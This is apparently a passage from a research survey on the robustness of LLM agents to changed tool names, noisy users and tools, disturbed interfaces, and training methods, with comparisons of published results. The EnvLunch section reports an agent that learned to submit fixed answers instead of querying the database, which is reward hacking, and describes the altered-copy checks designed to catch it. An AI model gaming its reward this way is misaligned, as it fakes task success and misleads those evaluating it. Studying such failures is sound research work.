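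The models' low overall average probably still overstates their ability. Some questions asked for a date and others for a yes or no, and the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have got all of those right. Accuracy was on average 18.9 points higher on the yes-or-no questions than on those that asked for a date.

The code-writing agent described earlier, which got about 95% right, ran on GPT-4o. With web search instead of code, GPT-4o averaged 43.69%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 59.29%. The agent's programs called the same calendar-conversion function that Miao and colleagues had used to produce the answer key, so their conversions could not differ from the key's. That advantage matters most for Islamic dates, which can differ by a day between countries.

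Writing code helps some models more than others. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) compared answering directly from a JSON response with writing code to extract the answer, and performance differed by 2% to 47% depending on the model. *SPAN* tests only question answering, but a tester could give an agent an appointment in the Hebrew calendar and run the task with and without a conversion tool. If the agent books the right day only with the tool, it understood the task but could not convert the date itself.

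## Does a failure show memorization, unfamiliarity or added difficulty?

Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of flight bookings, and its success rate falls when a tester changes the environment. The agent may have memorized a routine that no longer works. It may have learned the task but never encountered an environment like this one. Or the change may have made the task harder, so any agent would do worse. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same drop.

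### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the tester renames Bob's booking tool from "confirm_booking" to "finalize_q7", and the agent stops completing bookings. Four comparisons can help explain why. The tester can give the same task to a version of the model from before it was trained on bookings. The tester can also make a control edit by giving an equally odd name to a tool that Bob's task doesn't need. A third option is a familiar variant, in which the tester calls the booking tool "complete_purchase", a name the agent has encountered in online shops. Finally, the developer can retrain the agent with many different tool names.

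| Comparison | If the agent memorized a routine | If the setting is unfamiliar | If the task is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | Loses little | Loses little, unless its general training favored the original | Loses about as much as the agent |
| Control edit | No loss | Some loss | No loss |
| Familiar variant | Still fails, because the routine uses the old name | Succeeds | Depends on how much work the variant takes |
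| Agent retrained on varied names | Recovers and stops using the old name | Recovers on changes like those in training | Improves with practice, but the original stays easier |

Comparing the agent with an untrained model can't distinguish memorization from unfamiliarity, because both depend on what the agent saw in training. Retraining the agent is the weakest comparison, because we would expect some improvement under every explanation. If the agent keeps calling a tool by its old name after the tool has been renamed, that is more direct evidence of a memorized routine.

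### Models before and after training

In the PIPE tests by Gu and colleagues, renaming hurt models' performance far more after trajectory fine-tuning than before it. Added difficulty alone can't explain that difference.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. The model used 12 tools to answer questions about places, distances and ticket prices. One copy learned from recorded runs and another through reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 880 test tasks that each copy solved when the adult-ticket tool, "get_adult_cost_by_name", had a different name.

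| Name of the ticket tool | Before training | Trajectory fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| "fetch_grownup_price_using_name" | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| "get_1_adult_cost_by_name" | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |

Inserting a "1" into the name lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 15 points and the untrained model's by almost nothing, so the new name probably didn't make the task much harder. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result well either, because the synonym differs more from the original name but lowered the score less. The fine-tuned model may have gone back to using the old name when the new one looked almost the same. Its share of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17.3%.

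Another renaming, from "search_map_coordinates" to "lookup_location_latlong", gave a different result. The untrained model lost 5.2 points and the fine-tuned model lost 6.8. The new name may have been harder to use, although the model trained by reinforcement learning had no trouble with it. A tester therefore can't assume that all drops after renaming have the same cause, even within one experiment.

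### Training under noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues (May 2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested whether practice with unreliable users and tools makes agents more robust. In their method, NoisyAgent, an agent attempts each training task many times while another language model disturbs some of the attempts. The disturbances make the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded, or make tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or padded results. The user's goal stays the same.

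Training begins without noise. The program then tracks

Δ = success rate without noise − success rate with noise

and adds more frequent and severe noise whenever Δ falls below 0.05. At most half of the attempts are noisy. The program compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, and clean ones only with other clean ones, when it decides which actions to reinforce. Otherwise the agent could get credit simply for drawing an easier version of the task.

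The next table shows the published success rates, averaged over six areas, including retail, airlines and food delivery. Training without noise used GSPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Agent | Success without noise (%) | Success with noise (%) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
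| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

Noise reduced the success rates of the untrained models and the models trained without noise by about the same proportion. This suggests added difficulty more than a routine memorized in training, although the trained models lost slightly more in percentage points. The test is also hard by design, because *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tuned the noise to lower the success rate of OpenAI's o3 as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Noisy tools lowered even GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-Bench from 81% to 61%.

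Training with noise clearly helped, but the study can't show whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of noise. Nearly every type of noise in the test has a counterpart in training, and the results aren't broken down by type. The training tasks also came from the same two benchmarks as the test tasks.

Adding noise to every training attempt did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance on noisy delivery tasks. The model solved 13.3% of them, compared with 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full method.

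Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained agent is better at acting on information. In one retail task, a user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders, then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained agent returned both items. The untrained model failed in the same way on 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained agent solved under noise. But the trained agent was compared only with the untrained model here, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have fixed the same problem.

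### Training on some changes and testing on others

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over more directly in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks with altered requests, tool lists and tool descriptions, but never on errors from a running tool. In one test, the agent's first call returned an error, such as a timeout, and the agent passed if it then made the correct call.

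| Training | Success on original tasks (%) | Success after a tool error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Original tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Altered tasks, without tool errors | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training on altered tasks left the agent only slightly less fragile than the untrained model, with a gap of 23.1 points instead of 23.7. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that this gap is about 27% smaller than the one left by training on original tasks, but most of that reduction reversed fragility that training on original tasks had added.

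The agent may also have learned to keep trying rather than to read errors. Failures in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures from a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. An agent that always repeats a correct first call would do well on this test without reading the error. In an environment where the first call had already worked, the same habit would create a duplicate booking.

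A second experiment used misleading tool information, such as a name that makes a costly tool look cheap. Accuracy on these tasks was 18.8% after training on original tasks and 23.0% after training on other kinds of change. When a training set of the same size also included misleading information, accuracy reached 30.3%. So a little over a third of the total gain came without training on misleading information.

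Lv and colleagues found a similar mixture of broad and narrow gains when they added altered runs to trajectory fine-tuning. They tested four situations:

- A familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now forbids the old use.
- A tool's reply directs the agent to a replacement.
- The tools depend on one another in the reverse order.
- A necessary tool fails and there is no alternative, so the agent should say that it can't complete the task.

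The first three columns of results give the percentage change in accuracy from the original tasks. The last gives the percentage of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

| Added to training | Forbidden old use | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Errors with a way to recover | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
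| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renamed and reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All of these | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Practice with new tool names also helped when the tools' order changed, perhaps because the agent had learned to read the tool descriptions. But practice with recoverable errors barely helped the agent recognize fatal ones. The agent seems to have learned how to respond to certain messages, but not how to judge whether the task was still possible.

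Training a model on one kind of change doesn't always make it handle that kind well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, trained a model on five kinds of change and tested it on new tasks with the same kinds. It reports scores of 91.7% when the robot's own state shifted and 20.8% when the camera's calibration did. The training used only ten runs for each of eight tasks, so the low score could reflect the difficulty of the change or too little training.

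### Rewarding answers that survive changes to the state

Training can also reward an agent directly for responding to the state. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) did this with databases in a warm-up stage before ordinary training. A program creates each task by running a random series of database operations, such as filtering, joining and averaging, so nobody has to write a question or label an answer. The agent gets only the database and the final result, and has to find a series of operations that produces the same result.

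An agent could cheat by printing the result. If the hidden operation averages the fares in Bob's table, 300 and 500, an agent can match it by submitting the number 400 without calculating anything. The program therefore runs each submission in two or three altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. To make the copies, it deletes 30% of the rows from larger tables and, in tasks that use Python, also multiplies numeric columns by random factors. If a copy doubles the fares, the hidden operation returns 800 while the fixed answer stays at 400.

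The reward is

R = [1 + 0.5 × (1 − t/t_max)] × the lowest agreement in any copy,

where t is the number of turns the agent took and t_max is the limit. Agreement is 1 when the two results match exactly. Using the lowest value means that a fixed answer can't earn full reward by matching in one copy. Each copy works as a test of whether the answer changes with the facts, and the hidden operations supply the oracle.

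The agent trained without the copies stopped querying the database and submitted only fixed values. Its accuracy on 208 new warm-up tasks was 16.8%, below the untrained model's 28.1%. With the copies, accuracy reached 46.1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on labeled tasks, with and without the warm-up. Averaged over different amounts of training data, the warm-up raised accuracy on six data-analysis benchmarks by 9.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. On seven other benchmarks, the average gains were 5.5 points for the 9B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. The largest of these gains were on HotpotQA, a set of reading questions. The 4B model gained almost nothing on app use or spreadsheet editing. None of the test environments appeared in the warm-up.

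The researchers also tested other explanations for the gains. Training on text about the databases lowered average accuracy on the data-analysis benchmarks, as did imitating successful warm-up runs. Reinforcement learning on questions that the model wrote about the same databases raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.2 to 6.4 points, but changed the larger model's by −4.0 to +1.6 points. For the smaller model, more than half of the benefit may therefore come from general practice with databases.

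These benchmark gains show carry-over to new tasks, but not necessarily to new kinds of change. A test with hidden codes comes closer to showing the latter. The agent had to total one product's completed orders in a town, but the table used unfamiliar codes for the town, status and product. Marlborough might appear as "MLB" or "Mboro". Each of the three columns had four possible codings, giving 64 possible tables, or 6 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 64). A query that reveals the town's coding leaves 16 tables, or 4 bits.

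Models that had completed the warm-up ruled out more of these tables than untrained models or models given the alternative training. The warm-up deleted rows and rescaled numbers but never changed codes, so this result is evidence of a broader habit of inspecting data. However, the measure counts what a query could reveal, whether or not the agent used that information.

### Why recovery after retraining leaves the question open

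An agent retrained with five names for Bob's booking tool may learn to read the tool list, or it may just memorize the names. Either way it will recover on those five, so the developer needs to test a sixth. Someone who trains an agent to retry after timeouts should likewise test a case where the first booking went through despite the timeout.

Chen and Chen propose retraining agents on altered household games, but this has the same limit. A retrained agent that responds to "Nothing happens." may only have learned a fixed reply to that message, so the test should also include failure messages with different wording.

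A failure that persists after retraining is also ambiguous. In *GUI-Perturbed*, retraining on edited pages didn't fix the weakness on zoomed pages, but it changed only a small set of added weights, so the training may have been too limited. A broad improvement can also have several causes. RePAIR raised both the overall success rate and the share of task types solved for every user, so the model may have become better at the tasks as well as less dependent on one user's content.

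### Whether the cause matters

There is a good case for ignoring the cause of a failure. Bob has no flight whether the agent followed an old routine or couldn't work out a new one. Real software updates often make a task both less familiar and harder, so a tester who excludes every edit that adds difficulty will miss failures that users encounter. A company deciding whether to use an agent with a particular update mainly needs to know how often the agent fails after that update.

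A developer fixing the agent needs to know the cause of a failure, because the remedy depends on it. If the agent memorized tool names, varying them in training may help. *AdaReasoner* (2026) does this for a model that works with images, randomizing the names of tools and their parameters and rewording the descriptions. If the agent has never met a type of error, it needs practice with that type. In Lv and colleagues' tests, practice with recoverable errors was no substitute for practice with fatal ones. If a new tool lacks a clear description, writing one is the better remedy.

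Knowing the cause of a failure also helps to predict the next one. An agent that depends on the name "confirm_booking" will probably fail again when another airline calls the tool something else, but an agent that failed only because the new tool had no description may have no trouble with the other airline's tool.

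## Which kinds of change expose the most failures?

A developer who can test only a few kinds of change would want to start with those that break an agent most often. Sorting the published results by size doesn't identify them, because the experiments used different models and tasks. Renaming two actions lowered AgentLM-14B's WebShop score by 57 points, while giving agents every file an employee could see lowered their scores in *WorkWorlds* by 8.7 points, but the *WorkWorlds* agents ran on far newer models. There is also no obvious way to decide how many extra files make as big a change as two new names.

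The starting success rate also affects the comparison. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed web pages and phone apps while agents used them. Self-Operating Computer's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both agents lost about 14 percentage points, but that was 17% of Self-Operating Computer's successes and 43% of WebVoyager's.

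### Three ways to count failures

A tester can measure the effect of a change in at least three ways:

- **Points lost** is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the edited ones.
- **Broken share** is the share of originally passed tasks that the agent then fails.
- **Any-variant failure rate** is the share of all tasks that the agent fails in at least one of several variants of the same change.

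Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks. The tester then makes four variants of every task, two with renamed tools and two with extra files. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Renamed tools | Extra files |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tasks that now fail | The same 3 in both variants | 4 in each variant, all different |
| Failed tasks that now pass | None | The same 3 in both variants |
| Points lost | 15 | 5 |
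| Broken share | 30% | 40% |
| Any-variant failure rate | 65% | 75% |

Extra files look worse than renaming on two of the three measures. The exception is net points lost, because the agent's gains with extra files offset most of its losses.

Real results can conflict in the same way. After the phone interruptions in *D-GARA*, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more points than GPT-4o (11.8 compared with 8.6), but GPT-4o had the larger broken share (33% compared with 26%).

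Points lost is the best guide to how much worse an agent will perform overall. The broken share gives a developer more failures to investigate, but it includes failures that happen by chance. The any-variant rate suits a product that must work for every user, but it rises with the number of variants. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each variant will fail at least one of five in 41% of cases, and at least one of ten in 65%. Comparing kinds of change fairly therefore requires the same number of variants for each.

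### Disturbances on web pages and phones

Wu and colleagues tested seven agents on 207 tasks on copies of real websites and in Android apps. Five were web or desktop agents and two were phone agents. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at the original task and three at the disturbed one, and it passed if any attempt succeeded.

| Category | Examples | Net share of successes lost |
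|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, an error page, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Dialect, misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioral | A test for robots, scrolling that jumps between sections | 23.1% |
| Visual | Small or blurred text, a cookie banner | 16.0% |

Many of the visual changes leave the task intact, although a banner may add a step. Some temporal changes are faults that can block the task, such as an error page with a retry button that leads back to the same error. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the agents' ten-step limit, but that doesn't guarantee that every task remained possible. The step limit also caused failures. In one shopping task, an agent clicked a deceptive banner, eventually returned to the search box, and then ran out of steps.

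The categories also contain different tasks. Each task has one type of disturbance, and the 42 types average only about five tasks each. Incoming calls and notification banners eliminated every success, but the 35 phone tasks were split among seven types of disturbance. Agents solved 40% of the phone tasks without any disturbance, so each of these two types probably eliminated about two successes per agent.

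Results varied more between agents than between categories of change. After visual changes, OpenManus failed 6.2% of the tasks it had previously completed, while AppAgent failed 62.5%. In this setup, OpenManus received text from its tools and no screenshots, so a new font or color could hardly affect it.

Scoring the best of three attempts also makes losses look smaller. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task passes about 99% of tasks under this scoring. If its success rate per attempt falls to 50%, it still passes about 88%, so a 30-point loss looks like a loss of about 12 points.

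Wu and colleagues also found that the share of runs without an unsafe action fell for every agent, and for Claude's computer-use agent it fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. They then counted how many steps differed between an agent's original and disturbed runs. More steps differed under visual changes than under the other three categories, although visual changes reduced success the least. There is no matching count for pairs of undisturbed runs, so ordinary variation may explain much of the difference in steps.

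### Unclear requests and unreliable tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues compared noise from users with noise from tools on the same tasks. Their simulated users gave vague, contradictory or padded instructions, changed the subject, or probed the limits of the agent's knowledge. The tools failed, left out data, or returned wrong, misleading or excessive information. This table averages the success rates of the 25 model settings listed in the paper. VitaBench covers consumer services such as deliveries.

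| Benchmark | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often work out what a vague user meant, but can't reconstruct missing facts about the environment. The τ²-Bench results clearly support the conclusion, but on VitaBench the effects of the two kinds of noise differ by less than two points. Also, tuning the noise against o3, as described earlier, doesn't make the two kinds equally strong.

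The ranking of individual types is less stable. Across all tasks, contradictory instructions were the most harmful user type, and failed tool calls were the most harmful tool type. In the retail tasks, however, vague instructions did more harm than contradictory ones for all 17 models. In the delivery tasks, o3's success rate rose from 39% to 56% when users added redundant information. In the airline tasks, the reported scores for users who probed the agent's limits are identical to the noise-free scores for all 16 models, which suggests an error in the table or an edit that never took effect.

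Padding preserves the task as long as the user's goal stays the same. A contradictory request may require the agent to ask a question. Tool failures test whether the agent can retry or find another way to complete the task. For Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat models, noise in the middle of a run generally did more harm than noise near the beginning or end.

### Noise in what an agent learns from

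Some agents write down lessons, often called skills, after each task and read them before later tasks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, introduce RSE-Bench, which adds noise at four points in this process. It pads the instructions, adds irrelevant or similar evidence, deletes about a quarter of the text from the record of a run, or pairs a run's record with another run's result. The tasks and their scoring stay the same. Three learning methods, each with two models, produced these average losses over six benchmarks:

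| Noise | Points lost when added during learning | Points lost when added only during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Padded instructions | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Extra evidence | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Incomplete records | 3.1 | Not applicable |
| Mismatched results | 3.1 | Not applicable |

Learning without noise had raised success by only 4.8 points on average, so each kind of noise during learning removed more than half of the benefit. The four losses are within a point of one another, too close to rank reliably. The kinds of noise also differed in strength. On spreadsheet tasks, deletions affected every record that the two methods examined learned from, while mismatches affected only 15% to 21%.

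The effect of noise during testing can depend on what the agent has already learned. Yu and colleagues gave an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash skills learned from noise-free spreadsheet tasks. Padding the test instructions then lowered its success rate from 90.0% to 77.5%. Without those skills, padding raised it from 79.6% to 83.8%. Learning from tasks with padded instructions didn't help in this case, as the agent then solved only 71.3% of the padded test tasks.

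### Rewording and model size

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, published in March 2026, compares eight versions of each of 19 science and mathematics problems. One version is unchanged. Six either paraphrase the problem, reorder its facts, lengthen it, shorten it, or present it as an academic or business problem. The last adds a contrasting scenario, which can change the problem's meaning.

The contrasting scenario lowered each of the seven models' average scores by 0.09 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The academic and business versions had little effect on most models. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.17.

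The study concludes that model size doesn't predict robustness, mainly because the smaller Qwen3 model was the most stable of all, but its results are more mixed. The table gives the share of cases in which the score changed by less than 0.05.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The larger model was more stable in two of the three families. However, the smaller Hermes model did better by average size of change, so whether the larger model appears more stable depends on the measure.

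The score measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference solution, not whether the answer is right, so an answer with a wrong number can score well if its wording resembles the reference. Each model answered each version once, with a limit of 1,024 tokens that may have cut off longer reasoning. The models had no tools or environment, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can look things up.

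### Effects across studies

The next table lists these results with figures from earlier sections. The studies do not all use the same measure, and the rows are not ranked.

| Kind of change | Correct response | Study and date | Agents and tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New action names | Same | PIPE, 2026 | Four Qwen and Gemma models, ten environments | 8.1 points lost after trajectory fine-tuning, 1.9 before |
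| New names in code | Same | *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026 | Three models, software repairs | 6.0 to 7.4 points lost |
| Page at 70% zoom | Same control, new position | *GUI-Perturbed*, 2026 | Three small models, single clicks | 3.3 to 6.2 points lost |
| Visual changes | Same, sometimes with an extra step | Wu and colleagues, September 2026 | Seven agents, web and phone tasks | 16% of successes lost |
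| All accessible files | Same | *WorkWorlds*, 2026 | Three agents, eight office tasks | 8.7 points lost |
| Another user's content | Same, or the matching item | PAIR, 2026 | Six phone agents, 120 task types | 74% to 83% of task types failed for at least one of ten users |
| Translated text and data | Same | *SEATauBench*, 2026 | Three agents, customer service | 11 points lost |
| Unclear requests | Same, or ask | Wang and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 model settings, τ²-Bench | 7 points lost |
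| Unreliable tools | Recover and finish | Wang and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 model settings, τ²-Bench | 22 points lost |
| Delays and interruptions | Recover and finish | Wu and colleagues, September 2026 | Seven agents, web and phone tasks | 35% of successes lost |
| Actions fail silently | Notice and repeat | LOOKOUT, November 2026 | GiGPO-7B, household games | 4.5 points lost |
| Unconfirmed operation had no effect | Check and repeat | *AGIBenchmark*, 2026 | Fifteen open models, 12 tasks | 29 points below the version where it took effect |
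| Clock moves past an event | Different advice | Resumed conversations, November 2026 | Five models, 40 matched pairs | 43% of correct cases became wrong |

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between rows from different studies. In both *RealGUINoise* and *AgentNoiseBench*, changes that cut off or delayed information generally did more harm than changes to appearance or wording. That pattern is plausible, but neither study made its changes equally strong, and many of the most harmful changes were faults. In the code-repository study, renaming did the most harm among edits that preserve the task.

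Changing the facts that determine the correct action produced some of the largest effects, but mostly in weaker models. The frontier models in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* almost never repeated a timed-out request that had already taken effect. Success rates also understate the failures these tests can expose, such as the silent failures in LOOKOUT.

Several kinds of change have too little evidence behind them to rank. Few studies have tested agents on tasks with all dates shifted together, or on number formats and units that agents must read and write through tools. Whole-task tests of new screen layouts mostly use small or older models. *AgentPerturb* compared many kinds of edit, but without repeated runs.

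### A decisive comparison

A better experiment would give the same current agents the same tasks and apply one kind of change at a time. Each change would have a control edit of similar size in a part of the environment that the task doesn't need, or one that leaves the deciding fact alone. Bob's booking could have these versions:

| Kind of change | Edit | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Rename the booking tool | Rename a tool that Bob doesn't need |
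| Layout | Reverse the list of flights | Reverse the list of past trips |
| Content | Add 50 more expensive flights to Paris | Add 50 hotel records |
| Dates | Shift the whole task by 364 days | Shift only the past trips |
| Formats | Write fares with a decimal comma | Write baggage weights with a decimal comma |
| Facts | Swap the two fares | Raise the higher fare by the same amount |

No single unit measures the strength of all six edits. The tester could match them roughly by how often the edited material appears during a run and how many extra steps a known solution needs. Running each edit at two or three strengths would show whether the edits stay in the same order of harm. If renaming one tool does less harm than adding 50 flights, but renaming every tool does more, the ranking of name and content changes depends on their strength.

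The experiment also needs many runs. If about 30% of pairs differ by chance, the formula mentioned earlier requires roughly 940 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. Running 200 tasks five times each would provide 1,000 pairs. Doing this for the original, six edits and six controls takes 13,000 runs per agent at each strength. This is feasible, since Mahmud and colleagues made 17,280 runs in their main experiment on rewritten code. However, five runs of one task are not independent, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, and may need more tasks.

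The tester should choose the tasks using separate trial runs. If the tester kept only tasks that the agent passed in the source run, chance failures in the follow-up run would look like harm from the change. Each version of a task must have a known solution that passes the goal check, and after the price swap the old booking must fail that check.

For each kind of change, the tester would report all three measures and the loss from its control edit. A developer deciding what to fix first also needs to know how often each change occurs in use. A change that breaks 40% of tasks but affects one user in a thousand causes far fewer failures than one that breaks 5% of tasks for every user.
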